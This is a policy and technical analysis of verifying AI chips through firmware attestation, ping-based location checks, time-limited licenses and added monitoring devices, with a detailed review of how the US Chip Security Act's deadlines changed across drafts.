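One compromise is CNAS's idea of building in general features early and leaving them unused. These features might include protected keys, counters that software cannot reset and a port through which a separate security processor could observe the accelerator. IFP argues for general features because the hardware will have to serve policies that nobody has written yet. The port would also let a state that found a flaw in the security processor replace that processor and keep the accelerator.

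AI companies that want to protect their models could create the demand that some verification features would lack if they served only a treaty. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is meant to protect valuable models from theft, calls for accelerators that run only signed code and keep data encrypted everywhere outside the chip, even if an attacker controls the host computer. A treaty verifier needs nearly the same functions.

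*Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical model of how to govern AI agents, describes one way to separate the hardware from later rules. A signed license gives a chip a computing budget *β*, and the chip's circuits enforce a ceiling *Γ* that no license can exceed. The budget is easy to change, but the ceiling could go out of date as quickly as the export limits the A800 was designed to meet.

The main objection is that nobody can choose the right hooks before the protocol exists. Petrie and Aarne still list as an open question whether a checking processor on the network card could get trustworthy data from the accelerator's memory, since the data passes through parts an attacker might control. If the data is not trustworthy, the processor would have to move to the memory stack or the die, and a port at the edge of the board would be of little use. Hooks can also conflict with each other.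 When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory, which their checking processor would need to do.

A badly chosen hook could also make the chip less secure. A port that lets an inspector's device read a model could let a thief read it too, and a rival state would see the port as a backdoor. The risk would remain even if the port were left unused, unless the manufacturer could close the port permanently, for example by blowing a fuse.

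These objections apply to some hooks much more than to others. Protected keys and encrypted links are ready to specify, because customers want them and companies already build them, though work remains on letting several parties share control of the keys. Secure counters could follow once experts agree on what to count, and a poor choice would waste only a little space on the chip. A port with access to memory should wait until someone has built a checking processor and tested it against attacks. The authorization blocks should go onto a test chip before any manufacturer puts them in a product.

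## Technical assessments of what existing chips can do through firmware

Protected keys and encrypted links are nearly ready to specify, largely because accelerators already contain versions of them. New firmware can repurpose these features on chips already in data centers, without a new tape-out or a wait for older hardware to become obsolete. Such firmware can identify a chip, locate it roughly and limit how long it runs, but it provides much weaker evidence about what the chip computes.

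### The security blocks on current accelerators

Nvidia has published few details of its security hardware. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out much of the H100's design from patents, talks, open-source driver code and their own experiments. The GPU has three small processors that do no AI arithmetic. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip. The Secure Processor decrypts incoming data. According to Nvidia's patents, only the Secure Processor can read the GPU's identity key, which Nvidia burns into fuses during manufacture. Each GPU's key is unique and cannot be changed.

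Engineers call the signature check secure boot. By itself, it doesn't stop an owner from loading an old version that Nvidia signed before finding a flaw in it. Rollback protection prevents this by storing the lowest acceptable version number in memory whose value can only increase. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, quotes a product brief for one version of the H100 that attributes both protections to a device called the CEC. The CEC has to approve the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start from it.

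In confidential mode, the H100 blocks the rest of the machine from directly accessing most of its memory (for example, 90%). Data enters and leaves in encrypted form through a shared buffer. This requires a host CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's equivalent. Nvidia has now extended the mode to full Rubin racks, so verifiers also have to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. A talk at the CC Summit (2026) covered this problem in June.

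AMD lists similar blocks in its brochure for the Instinct MI350 series: secure boot, secure updates, attestation and protection for the links between GPUs. Its attestation follows an industry standard called DICE, in which the chip derives its keys in a chain. It starts with a secret *k*₀ from the factory, and at each step of start-up it computes

*k*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ)

where *H* is a function that nobody can practically reverse and *m*ᵢ is a hash of the next piece of firmware. If someone alters a piece, its hash changes and so does every later key. The altered chip then can't sign with the key that the verifier expects.

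### One attestation exchange

Suppose a verifier wants to check an H100. A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out the exchange roughly as follows:

1. The verifier generates a nonce and sends it to the machine.
2. Software on the machine passes the request to the GPU's driver, which passes it to the GPU.
3. The GPU gathers its measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs them together with the nonce.
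4. The verifier obtains the GPU's certificate, follows its chain of signatures back to Nvidia and checks that Nvidia has not revoked it.
5. The verifier uses the certificate to check the signature on the report.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes for that version of the driver and firmware.

The nonce stops the owner from sending an old report made before the machine was changed. Nvidia runs one service for the reference values, another for the certificate checks, and a third that does the whole verification for the customer.

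Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists entries in the attestation result, such as the driver version, whether the nonce matched and whether the measurement check succeeded. These entries establish that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware. They contain nothing about the program on the GPU, the people using it or the building it is in.

A verifier from another company may still rely on Nvidia. When a customer asks Intel's attestation service to check a GPU alone, the service forwards the evidence to Nvidia and copies Nvidia's answer into its own certificate. Intel recommends checking the CPU and GPU together, because the CPU's protected environment establishes trust in the GPU. A rival state could compare the evidence with the reference values on its own computers, but those values and the root certificate would still come from Nvidia.

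A rival state would also struggle to find out which processor it was trusting. According to Nvidia's patents, the Secure Processor signs the report, but according to a presentation cited by Gu and colleagues, the Foundation Security Processor does. In the forum post's account, the GPU System Processor supplies the signed measurements. Gu and colleagues think the difference between the first two doesn't matter to users. That is fair for a bank, but a rival state's engineers would need to know which processor to examine.

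Firmware is sufficient to verify a chip's identity, and recent Nvidia chips need no further development for this purpose. A verifier with a registry of chips could challenge each one and investigate those that did not respond, but it would learn nothing about unregistered chips.

### Location by timed signals

A location check times the same signed response. Light in glass fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and a 10-millisecond round trip allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers. The limit of 1,500 kilometers for the same response time assumed the speed of light in a vacuum.

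The smaller circle is valid only if the signal went through ordinary fiber. Microwave links carry signals through the air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. A smuggler is unlikely to build a chain of radio towers to answer a ping, but a state could, so the verifier should use the larger circle against a state.

The chip also needs time to sign. If the response takes time *t*, signing takes *p* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the distance is at most

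*d* = *v*(*t* − *p*)/2

If the verifier overestimates *p*, the time it subtracts for signing, an owner could make the chip sign faster than expected and move it farther away without detection. A careful verifier would subtract only the signing time that no chip could avoid. Over fiber, each millisecond of signing time that isn't subtracted adds 100 kilometers to the circle's radius. CSET, the Georgetown research center, considers 20 miles the best achievable accuracy, which corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time.

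Distinguishing countries is often much easier. The southern tip of China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal needs about 13 milliseconds for the round trip. If a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid response from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in mainland China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, the study by Brass and Aarne that estimated a cost below $1 million, found that timed checks are less precise than GPS but harder to fake. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data center, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS, the think tank that published the study, wanted chip designers to start experimenting with timed checks voluntarily.

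The industry has disputed that such checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called proposed tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the act's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm the account, and Foster has nothing in writing. But the company has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which is evidence against the claim that checks on this scale are impossible.

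Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the better objection that location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore would return the same ping whether it was running cloud services for an American company or was part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Voltgrid News similarly points out that location checks can't show who is using a rented chip from abroad.

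### The CSET study

The most thorough assessment of location checks is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Feldgoise, Tavenner lists the five categories they compared: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation covered GPS, guesses based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed pings. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. All the other methods failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

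The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than pings. This is unsurprising for a large fleet, because a server can challenge another thousand chips at almost no extra cost, whereas an inspector has to visit another building. The comparison is less informative about whether pings are worth having at all. CSET calls the cost of a full system "feasible but non-trivial", which suggests a higher cost than the 2024 estimate of under $1 million.

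Pings would mainly give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, leads on which chips to ask about. An inspector would still have to go and look. Tavenner quotes an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, so even an imperfect source of leads could be valuable. CSET nevertheless warns that pings have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Voltgrid News reports one of them, which is that a well-resourced adversary might be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

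IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also notes that timed checks reveal little before installation, while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip could go from the factory to a smuggler without responding to a landmark. The regulator would need to set a deadline for each chip's first response and treat a missed deadline as a reason to investigate. IAPS suggests using pings as the first line of detection, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong. A video tour is less reliable than an inspection because the owner could stage it or generate it with AI.

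CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS requires a particular one. It wants one body to keep track of where each chip should be, even after resale, and a certified third party to run the servers. Choosing who runs them would be harder under a treaty. A landmark server near the chip narrows its possible location to the smallest area, but the server would often be on the territory of the inspected state, which might tamper with it.

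Pings are also better suited to export controls than to a treaty. A state could keep a secret data center 10 miles from a declared one, and ping timing alone would not reliably tell them apart. Firmware is enough to detect smuggling between distant countries, and the work takes months, as it did for Fleet Intelligence. Against a state that can extract keys, Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to four years is more realistic.

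### Time-limited licenses

A license lets the regulator act on a failed check. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing as an option for less trusted buyers, or for wider use if the risks of AI come to justify it. Petrie worked out a minimal version that firmware alone could provide.

The licenses work much like those for the authorization blocks, but one file covers a whole chip. The file contains the chip's identity, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles. The regulator's public key is in the firmware instead of the circuits. The chip accepts only license numbers higher than any it has used before.

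Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about six and a half days on a GPU running at 1.8 billion cycles a second. An H100 working at full speed on 8-bit arithmetic could perform at most about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need at least 90,000 licenses, or about nine for each of 10,000 chips. Petrie designed the scheme to switch chips on or off, but treaty inspectors could also count licenses to work out an upper limit on how much computing a state had done. The limit would be loose, because a chip uses up its allowance just as fast when it's waiting for data.

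The hard part is recording which licenses a chip has used. Owners can often rewrite ordinary flash memory, so they could restore an earlier state. Petrie prefers one-time fuses, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it has 100 and uses one per license, it could accept a license only every 18 days on average over five years, so each license would have to cover nearly three times as many cycles as in the example. The chip also loses its remaining allowance whenever it powers off. A GPU that needed a new license every week because of restarts would use up all 100 fuses in less than two years.

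In Petrie's alternative, the regulator would sign a fresh nonce each time a chip starts, as in the authorization blocks. This needs no permanent memory, but a data center recovering from a power cut would need thousands of signatures before it could resume work. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the security features the scheme requires. They don't show how much protected memory is free, so only Nvidia can say which of the two versions would work.

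Petrie estimated that the firmware would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, and thought that in the best case both new and already sold chips could have it within a year. A hardware version would take two to four years. Both could use the same license files, so a government could start with firmware and keep its approval system when better chips arrived. Petrie also thought the scheme would probably be simpler than Nvidia's mining limit, because it doesn't have to recognize a type of workload. That comparison supports the short schedule, but miners quickly got around Nvidia's limit, so it gives little reason to expect the scheme to be secure.

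*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that shut themselves down outside an authorized area. A regulator could get much the same effect with existing hardware blocks by renewing licenses only for chips that pass a location check. The license has to expire by itself because, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents such firmware as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that still work, not as perfect security.

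An owner could also stockpile licenses and keep computing after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes requiring attested evidence that a chip has used its old licenses before it gets new ones. In a treaty, the size of the permitted stockpile would determine how long a state could keep computing after the agreement collapsed, so negotiators would have to choose between quick enforcement and protection against a rival that withheld licenses in bad faith.

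### Evidence about workloads

Existing chips collect data about their work. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic over the chip's links. Software trained on similar readings has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The software ran in clouds whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises a training run.

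Even without disguise, a monitor with 95% accuracy would raise mostly false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose it examines 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would find 19 of the training runs and raise 49 false alarms, so inspectors would spend most of their time on jobs that aren't training runs. That may be acceptable for a domestic regulator who can ask the company for its records, but a rival state would have to demand an explanation 68 times.

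Confidential computing is a more precise approach. Both sides would approve the system software in which the developer would train the model. The CPU would attest that the approved software was running, the GPUs would attest their firmware, and the software would record hashes of the code, data and model. All of these steps use existing circuits.

The record is hard to check when a developer tries to disguise the code, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. The approach would also have to work across thousands of GPUs. It gives no information about machines running other software, so a state could train a permitted model inside the approved system and a forbidden one outside it.

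Firmware is enough for readings that a cooperative company wants to share, and developers could add signed reports of them within months. It is not yet enough to prove what a model's training involved. That would require a protocol that doesn't exist yet and that no published estimate covers. Until someone works it out, nobody can be sure whether it will need new circuits. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation and saving enclosed auxiliary processors for cases that need more assurance. That seems right, since a weak reading is still useful when the regulator can check it against electricity bills and staff interviews.

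### Security processors, network monitors and power meters

The other way to avoid making a new die is to add a device. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several generations of its network cards and the switch that connects Rubin GPUs. The root of trust behind their attestations can be inside the device or in a separate part. Nvidia (2025) documents a standard set of messages that a verifier can use to request a device's certificates, challenge it and collect its measurements. Engineers would still have to build a treaty monitor into a network card, but an inspector would already have a way to check its firmware.

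Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of devices: network taps that would copy the data passing between accelerators, and a small computing cluster, trusted by both sides, that would rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results matched. To rerun a thousandth of the work of a 100,000-GPU data center, the cluster would need about 100 GPUs of similar speed, so the cost looks modest. However, a developer might write code or prepare data designed to pass a partial check while hiding something in the rest, and this problem remains open.

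Inspectors would use sensors such as power meters to look for undeclared work. If a data center declares one training run but uses enough electricity for two, inspectors would have reason to ask why. Training the BLOOM language model consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, an average of 150 kilowatts. A meter could easily detect that load but not its cause, since climate simulations also run for weeks at high power. No published study gives the rate of false alarms. Inspectors would need to combine the readings with an estimate of how efficiently the declared job should run, which Baker and colleagues also list as an open research problem.

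Both states can help design these devices, and the work could take from a few months for a basic microcontroller to three years for a secure processor with an enclosure. But the owner physically controls the cables, so inspectors have to check that no second cable bypasses the tap and no second power line bypasses the meter. Added devices therefore depend on inspectors more than location pings do.

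### What firmware cannot change

New firmware has no effect until the chip's owner installs it. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law where possible, and otherwise making it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. These measures would not reach the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already sold, whose buyers have good reason to keep the old version. Rollback protection prevents a return to that version only after the owner has installed the new one.

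Firmware can't add missing circuits, such as a tamper-resistant counter or a memory encryption engine, or repair flaws in the die. An update can sometimes work around a flaw, though the chip then runs slower. Otherwise, the owner has to replace the chip. If attackers learned how to read the keys of an entire chip generation, Nvidia could revoke the certificates, but honest owners would lose their attestations too.

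Published research has defeated some confidential-computing protections using physical access to the machine. The makers' threat models, meaning the attacks they promise to resist, only partly cover such access. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's model covers an attacker who controls the host's operating system, can change the GPU's settings and can read the traffic between CPU and GPU. It excludes attackers who open the GPU's package, which Nvidia considers highly impractical, so the H100 does not encrypt the memory inside. The Intel and AMD CPU protections that Nvidia builds on are also designed for a host under an attacker's control, and they encrypt the memory outside the processor. None of these designs guarantees that the machine stays available, because whoever runs it can always switch it off.

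Those choices suit cloud customers, because a cloud company would risk its whole business by dismantling GPUs to read a client's data. But a state under inspection could have a government laboratory dismantle the chips, or could switch them off to avoid a check.

### Smugglers, companies and states

The security a chip needs depends on what an attack is worth to the attacker. A smuggler will give up if unlocking a chip costs more than the markup on it. An attack that needs a week of skilled laboratory work per GPU would make smuggling unprofitable even if it always succeeded. Firmware licenses and pings can therefore be useful against smugglers despite their known weaknesses.

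A company has more engineers but also more to lose if it is caught. It needs to keep buying chips, its staff can report it, and a court can order it to produce records. It is less likely to tamper with thousands of chips than to misdescribe its work or rent GPUs through a subsidiary. Attestation can't detect either, so regulators also need customer records and audits.

The adversaries in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* are stronger. The main one is a secret non-governmental project with a billion-dollar budget for unlocking at least 10,000 chips. For 10,000 chips, that is $100,000 per chip, more than three times the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, so the project could afford laboratory work that no smuggler would pay for. The paper warns that firmware off-switches may have single points of failure that such a project could attack.

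The paper's most ambitious adversary is a state, which may also be involved in designing and manufacturing the chips. Firmware alone should not be expected to stop such an adversary. Ansari proposes a more realistic standard, modeled on nuclear inspections, under which the hardware only has to make tampering evident. But the state would have to agree to let inspectors visit the chips.

The table compares the time to first use with the two years or more a change to the die would take. Functions that run on installed chips also avoid much of the wait for older hardware to become obsolete. The last column is a judgment based on the attacks and threat models above.

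| Function | Are existing blocks sufficient? | Time saved over new silicon | Strongest adversary it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes, on recent Nvidia chips | Two years or more | A company; a state only with inspections |
| Location by timed signals | Yes, for telling distant countries apart | Well over a year | A smuggler; most companies |
| Time-limited licenses | Probably, depending on the protected memory left | One to three years, on Petrie's estimates | A smuggler; a company subject to audits |
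| Readings of computing activity | Yes, but the evidence is weak | Well over a year | None; the owner has to cooperate |
| Proof of what a training run did | No; the protocol does not exist | Unknown | None yet |
| Network taps and power meters | No; they need added devices | From nothing to about two years | Potentially a state, with inspectors on site |

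## Legislative record: the deadlines set by the US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a location check, or an accepted substitute, as a condition for exporting advanced AI chips. Firmware on existing chips could support such checks within months. The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China rather than to verify a treaty, but its drafts set deadlines for features that researchers mostly discuss without dates. Those deadlines have changed as members of Congress and industry argued over them.

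### How the deadlines moved

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on May 8, 2025. The original text, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export. The Secretary also had to assess within a year what other mechanisms to add, and require any that were appropriate within two more years. The assessment had to cover workload verification, which an agreement on AI training would need most.

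Later drafts allowed more time and more methods. A July 2025 redraft on the U.S. House website added on-site audits to the permitted mechanisms. In August, Representative Bill Huizenga, who introduced the House bill, drafted a version for the previous year's defense bill. That version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, already allowed two years for the assessment.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, by 42 votes to 0, according to the conservative group American Compass. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which extended the deadline for the first requirement from 180 days to one year and replaced "shall" with "may" in the sentence about further mechanisms. The Secretary could therefore assess those mechanisms without acting on them.

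Huizenga submitted the next version on June 28 as an amendment to this year's defense bill. Under the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose rules within 270 days and have a final rule and a requirement in place within a year. It would assess possible enhancements within two years and again in each of the next three years. It would have up to two years after each assessment to require the enhancements it considered appropriate.

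| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| How far it goes | Location verification on every covered chip | Check for diversion, as far as practicable | Check for diversion, as far as Commerce's own report recommends |
| Reports of diversion, tampering or failed checks | Required | Required | Optional |
| First assessment of further mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
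| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
| Latest date to require them after the first assessment | Three years | Four years | Four years |

The Act's deadlines fit fairly well with technical estimates of about a year for firmware, in Petrie's best case, and up to four years for new hardware. The drafters may never have seen those estimates, but they set short deadlines only for methods that already existed.

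The one-year deadline is weaker evidence about on-chip features than it first appears. Under the June text, Commerce could accept periodic audits at the customer's site, or a statement from an American company that it still controls all its chips abroad. Pings to a landmark server are another option, but Commerce could meet the deadline without them if it had doubts about them. American Compass describes the bill as requiring location verification technology, which was true of the May 2025 text but isn't necessarily true of the June one.

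### What the June text would not require

The first requirement has to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Read literally, this rules out new silicon and any method that engineers perfect during the following year. If the bill became law this winter, Nvidia's signed attestations would qualify, and timed pings probably would too. The condition does not apply to the later enhancements, so any new circuit would have to be part of those.

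Even there, the text limits hardware requirements. Nothing in it directs the Secretary to mandate a location check that "requires physical changes to hardware." This restriction covers only location checks and limits only what the section orders Commerce to do, so Commerce might still be able to require, say, better protection for a chip's keys as an enhancement. But officials would have to defend that decision against companies that could cite this clause, and lawyers could dispute its scope.

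A related clause makes the same provision for mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, and gives kill switches and geofencing as examples. Petrie's embedded authorization blocks are close to what the clause describes, because they stop a chip that has no valid license. The May 2025 text took the opposite approach, directing Commerce to study ways to modify illegally acquired chips.

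The June text also drops workload verification from the list of methods to study. The original let Commerce consider mechanisms that served any national security or foreign policy objective, which could easily have included an AI agreement. The new list of purposes covers export compliance, diversion, smuggling intermediaries, American technology leadership, orderly implementation and industry feedback. Commerce could still study other ways to prevent unauthorized use, but a counter of training operations would be hard to justify under the new purposes, because a company that trains too large a model on its own chips is not smuggling.

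For an agreement that binds the United States, the most serious gap is that the act's requirements do not apply to chips inside the country. Chinese inspectors would want evidence from places like OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, which the act would not provide. It would not cover Huawei chips in China either, because it applies to exports subject to American law. Its checks would apply mainly to American chips in other countries, which matter for smuggling but are not the main concern of two states that want to limit each other's training runs.

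A hardware enhancement might reach American data centers anyway. Nvidia sells the same architectures at home and abroad, and putting a new circuit on every die would probably be cheaper than designing a separate die for export. The circuit would then be available if it were later needed for a treaty, as CNAS proposed for general-purpose features. But nobody would have the right to query it in the United States, and Nvidia could leave it switched off.

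The act's definition of a covered chip also excludes central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. A verifier who wanted to know what a cluster had trained would need evidence from both, because the H100's confidential mode depends on a protected CPU and the switches carry the traffic between GPUs. Commerce could therefore require a useful location check under the act, but would struggle to build a workload check from the covered chips.

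The act could still help create some of the institutions a treaty would need. The Commerce Department could keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip, and could require designers, sellers and exporters to supply the information. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty. It would be a good start on a chip registry, though it would not cover chips in the United States.

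### What the House passed, and the position in December

The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The bill probably did not include the Chip Security Act. Huizenga had submitted the June text to the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor, but his entry in the list of floor amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* concerns missile technology and the AUKUS pact with Australia and Britain. The unanimous March vote was a committee vote, so it did not commit the full House.

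The act's main route into law has been the Senate. On July 15, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill, would include the act and two other bills on chip exports. In August, American Compass and two other conservative groups asked House leaders to keep all three in the final version, which suggests that the House had not already passed them. Semafor reported at the time that the White House opposed the three bills.

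The last known obstacle in Congress was Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which had been assigned Cotton's bill. On December 3 Scott signaled support for including the chip measures in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that leaders might release the defense package within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act now has a good chance of becoming law. Its deadlines could still change, since the negotiators can depart from the June text.

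### Industry's objection and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association had some grounds in March for calling the tracking mandates new and untested, because Nvidia did not make Fleet Intelligence generally available until May and CSET did not publish its comparison of tracking methods until September. The association's suggestion that the mandates were "potentially infeasible" was always harder to defend, because the bill's sponsors had claimed since its introduction that the technology existed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

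Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private view supports the sponsors. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's reaction to the technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America reports that Foster did not ask why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. The account deserves some caution because it is unconfirmed and Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical. It is plausible, though, given what Nvidia's attestation service already does.

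Foster and the association could both be partly right. According to MIT Technology Review, the toughest option in the bill would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online. Nvidia's engineers can probably make that work for a cooperative customer, but a mandate also has to work when the owner wants to cheat, when a chip passes to a third company, and in countries whose privacy laws restrict what a server may report. Commerce would have to address those privacy laws in its proposed rules. A company could reasonably be confident that it can build the signal but still worry about being held responsible for every chip that fails to send one.

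Chip design cycles are a weak objection to the first requirement, which companies can meet without new hardware, but a better one to the enhancements. If Commerce finished an assessment and required a new circuit in exports two years later, companies would have a year less than the three years Petrie and Aarne cite for a major architectural change. They would have to start work before the rule existed or stop exporting for a while.

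Commerce could also waive any requirement of the section if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not solved the problems caused by a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding, but growing sales of Huawei chips would make them easier to meet. Commerce could therefore waive the requirement for a feature that put Nvidia at a disadvantage abroad just as it became more important to verify Chinese chips.

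Under the Act, the Commerce Department's reports may recommend looser export controls for countries that receive chips with security mechanisms, and the department must also develop incentives for the industry to adopt these mechanisms. The prospect of larger markets could give Nvidia a commercial reason to keep a feature through several chip generations, which a feature built for a treaty would otherwise lack.

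### The complaint that the deadlines are too long

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects instead that the deadlines allow too much time. If the act passes this month, basic mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and Rehman expects dangerous AI to arrive before some of the later deadlines. Because the deadlines are only upper limits, Rehman would like Commerce to finish well ahead of them. Rehman also criticizes the audits, because "periodic" visits need not be unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

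Pressure from industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association, may have caused the longer deadlines, as Rehman assumes. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credits both industry feedback and technical assistance from the administration. But the August 2025 draft already included the two-year assessment, before the association objected in March 2026.

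The complaint is largely justified for location checks. Existing chips can sign a response to a ping, so most of the added six months would go to reports, public comments and rule-writing. Some of that time would be useful, because Commerce has to decide who runs the landmark servers and what happens after a failed check, but it could do much of this work before the deadline for the first report. A hurried rule could do more harm for new circuits, since designers would have to build what Commerce specified and could not correct it with an update.

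### The delay that lawmaking adds

Suppose the president signs the June text on December 31, 2026, and Commerce uses all the time it has. Suppose also that chip designers wait until a new circuit is compulsory before they begin work on it. Taking three years from the start of design to the first deliveries gives these dates, with the May 2025 text for comparison:

| Step | If the May 2025 text became law | If the June 2026 text became law |
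|---|---|---|
| First report to Congress | December 2027 | July 2027 |
| First requirement, using existing techniques | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| First assessment of further mechanisms | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| Latest requirement from that assessment | December 2029 | December 2030 |
| First deliveries of chips with a new circuit | December 2032 | December 2033 |

Rehman's worst case is also a four-year wait for a requirement. The June text allows a longer wait because the assessments repeat. Commerce could complete the last one in December 2031 and require a mechanism identified in it as late as December 2033, seven years after enactment. The first chips with that mechanism would then arrive at the end of 2036. The Secretary "may" impose enhancements but does not have to, so a requirement might never come.

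Nvidia's product schedule could add to the wait. If the company continues to release a new architecture every two years after Feynman, the next ones would come out in about 2030, 2032 and 2034. A team that began in December 2030 and spent 22 months on design and testing would tape out in the fall of 2032, too late for that year's architecture. Its circuit would have to wait for a revised version in 2033, if that version had a new die, or for the 2034 architecture.

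The act is unlikely to affect Feynman's circuits even if Commerce moves quickly. The first report would be due in July 2027, within the estimated window for Feynman's tape-out, and the proposed rule would follow in September. A feature that designers first heard about in either document would come too late for the original die. Commerce could still influence Feynman's firmware.

Much of the worst-case delay is avoidable. The first report has to identify research that could make the mechanisms more robust, and Commerce could include a draft hardware specification with it. If designers started from that draft in July 2027, the first chips could ship in mid-2030, about three and a half years earlier than in the table. This would be risky for designers, because Commerce might change the specification or never require it. A government purchase order or a promise of easier exports could justify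 the risk.

The Chip Security Act would not give a treaty verifier access to chips in the United States. That would need separate legislation or a treaty with its own implementing law. If the president signs the Act at the end of December, it will have taken almost 20 months from introduction to enactment. If a law on treaty features took as long to enact, gave Commerce the same four years, and designers waited until then to start, the first chips would ship nearly nine years after the law was introduced. A law that contained a finished specification and took effect immediately would cut that to less than five years.

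## Calculating the latest date to specify a feature

Three delays separate the specification of a new circuit from the training run it is meant to verify. The latest useful date for the specification is

*S* = *T* − (*D* + *F* + *R*)

where *T* is the start of the run, *D* is the time from specification to tape-out, *F* is the time from tape-out to volume production, and *R* is the time from volume production to a cluster large enough for a frontier model. Take a run that starts in January 2030. If the three delays last 18, 12 and 9 months, the latest date was October 2026. Delays of 9, 9 and 6 months would move it to January 2028, and delays of 30, 15 and 12 months to April 2025. None of these durations is absurd, yet the deadlines are almost three years apart.

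### Dates for new silicon, devices and firmware

Nvidia's record gives better values for the first two delays. A three-year cycle leaves 22 months before tape-out, and Rubin took up to 14 months after tape-out to reach its first customers. The 22-month figure is the weaker of the two, since *Design Conductor 2.0* puts the work before tape-out at 18 to 36 months for teams of hundreds of people, who usually start from an existing design.

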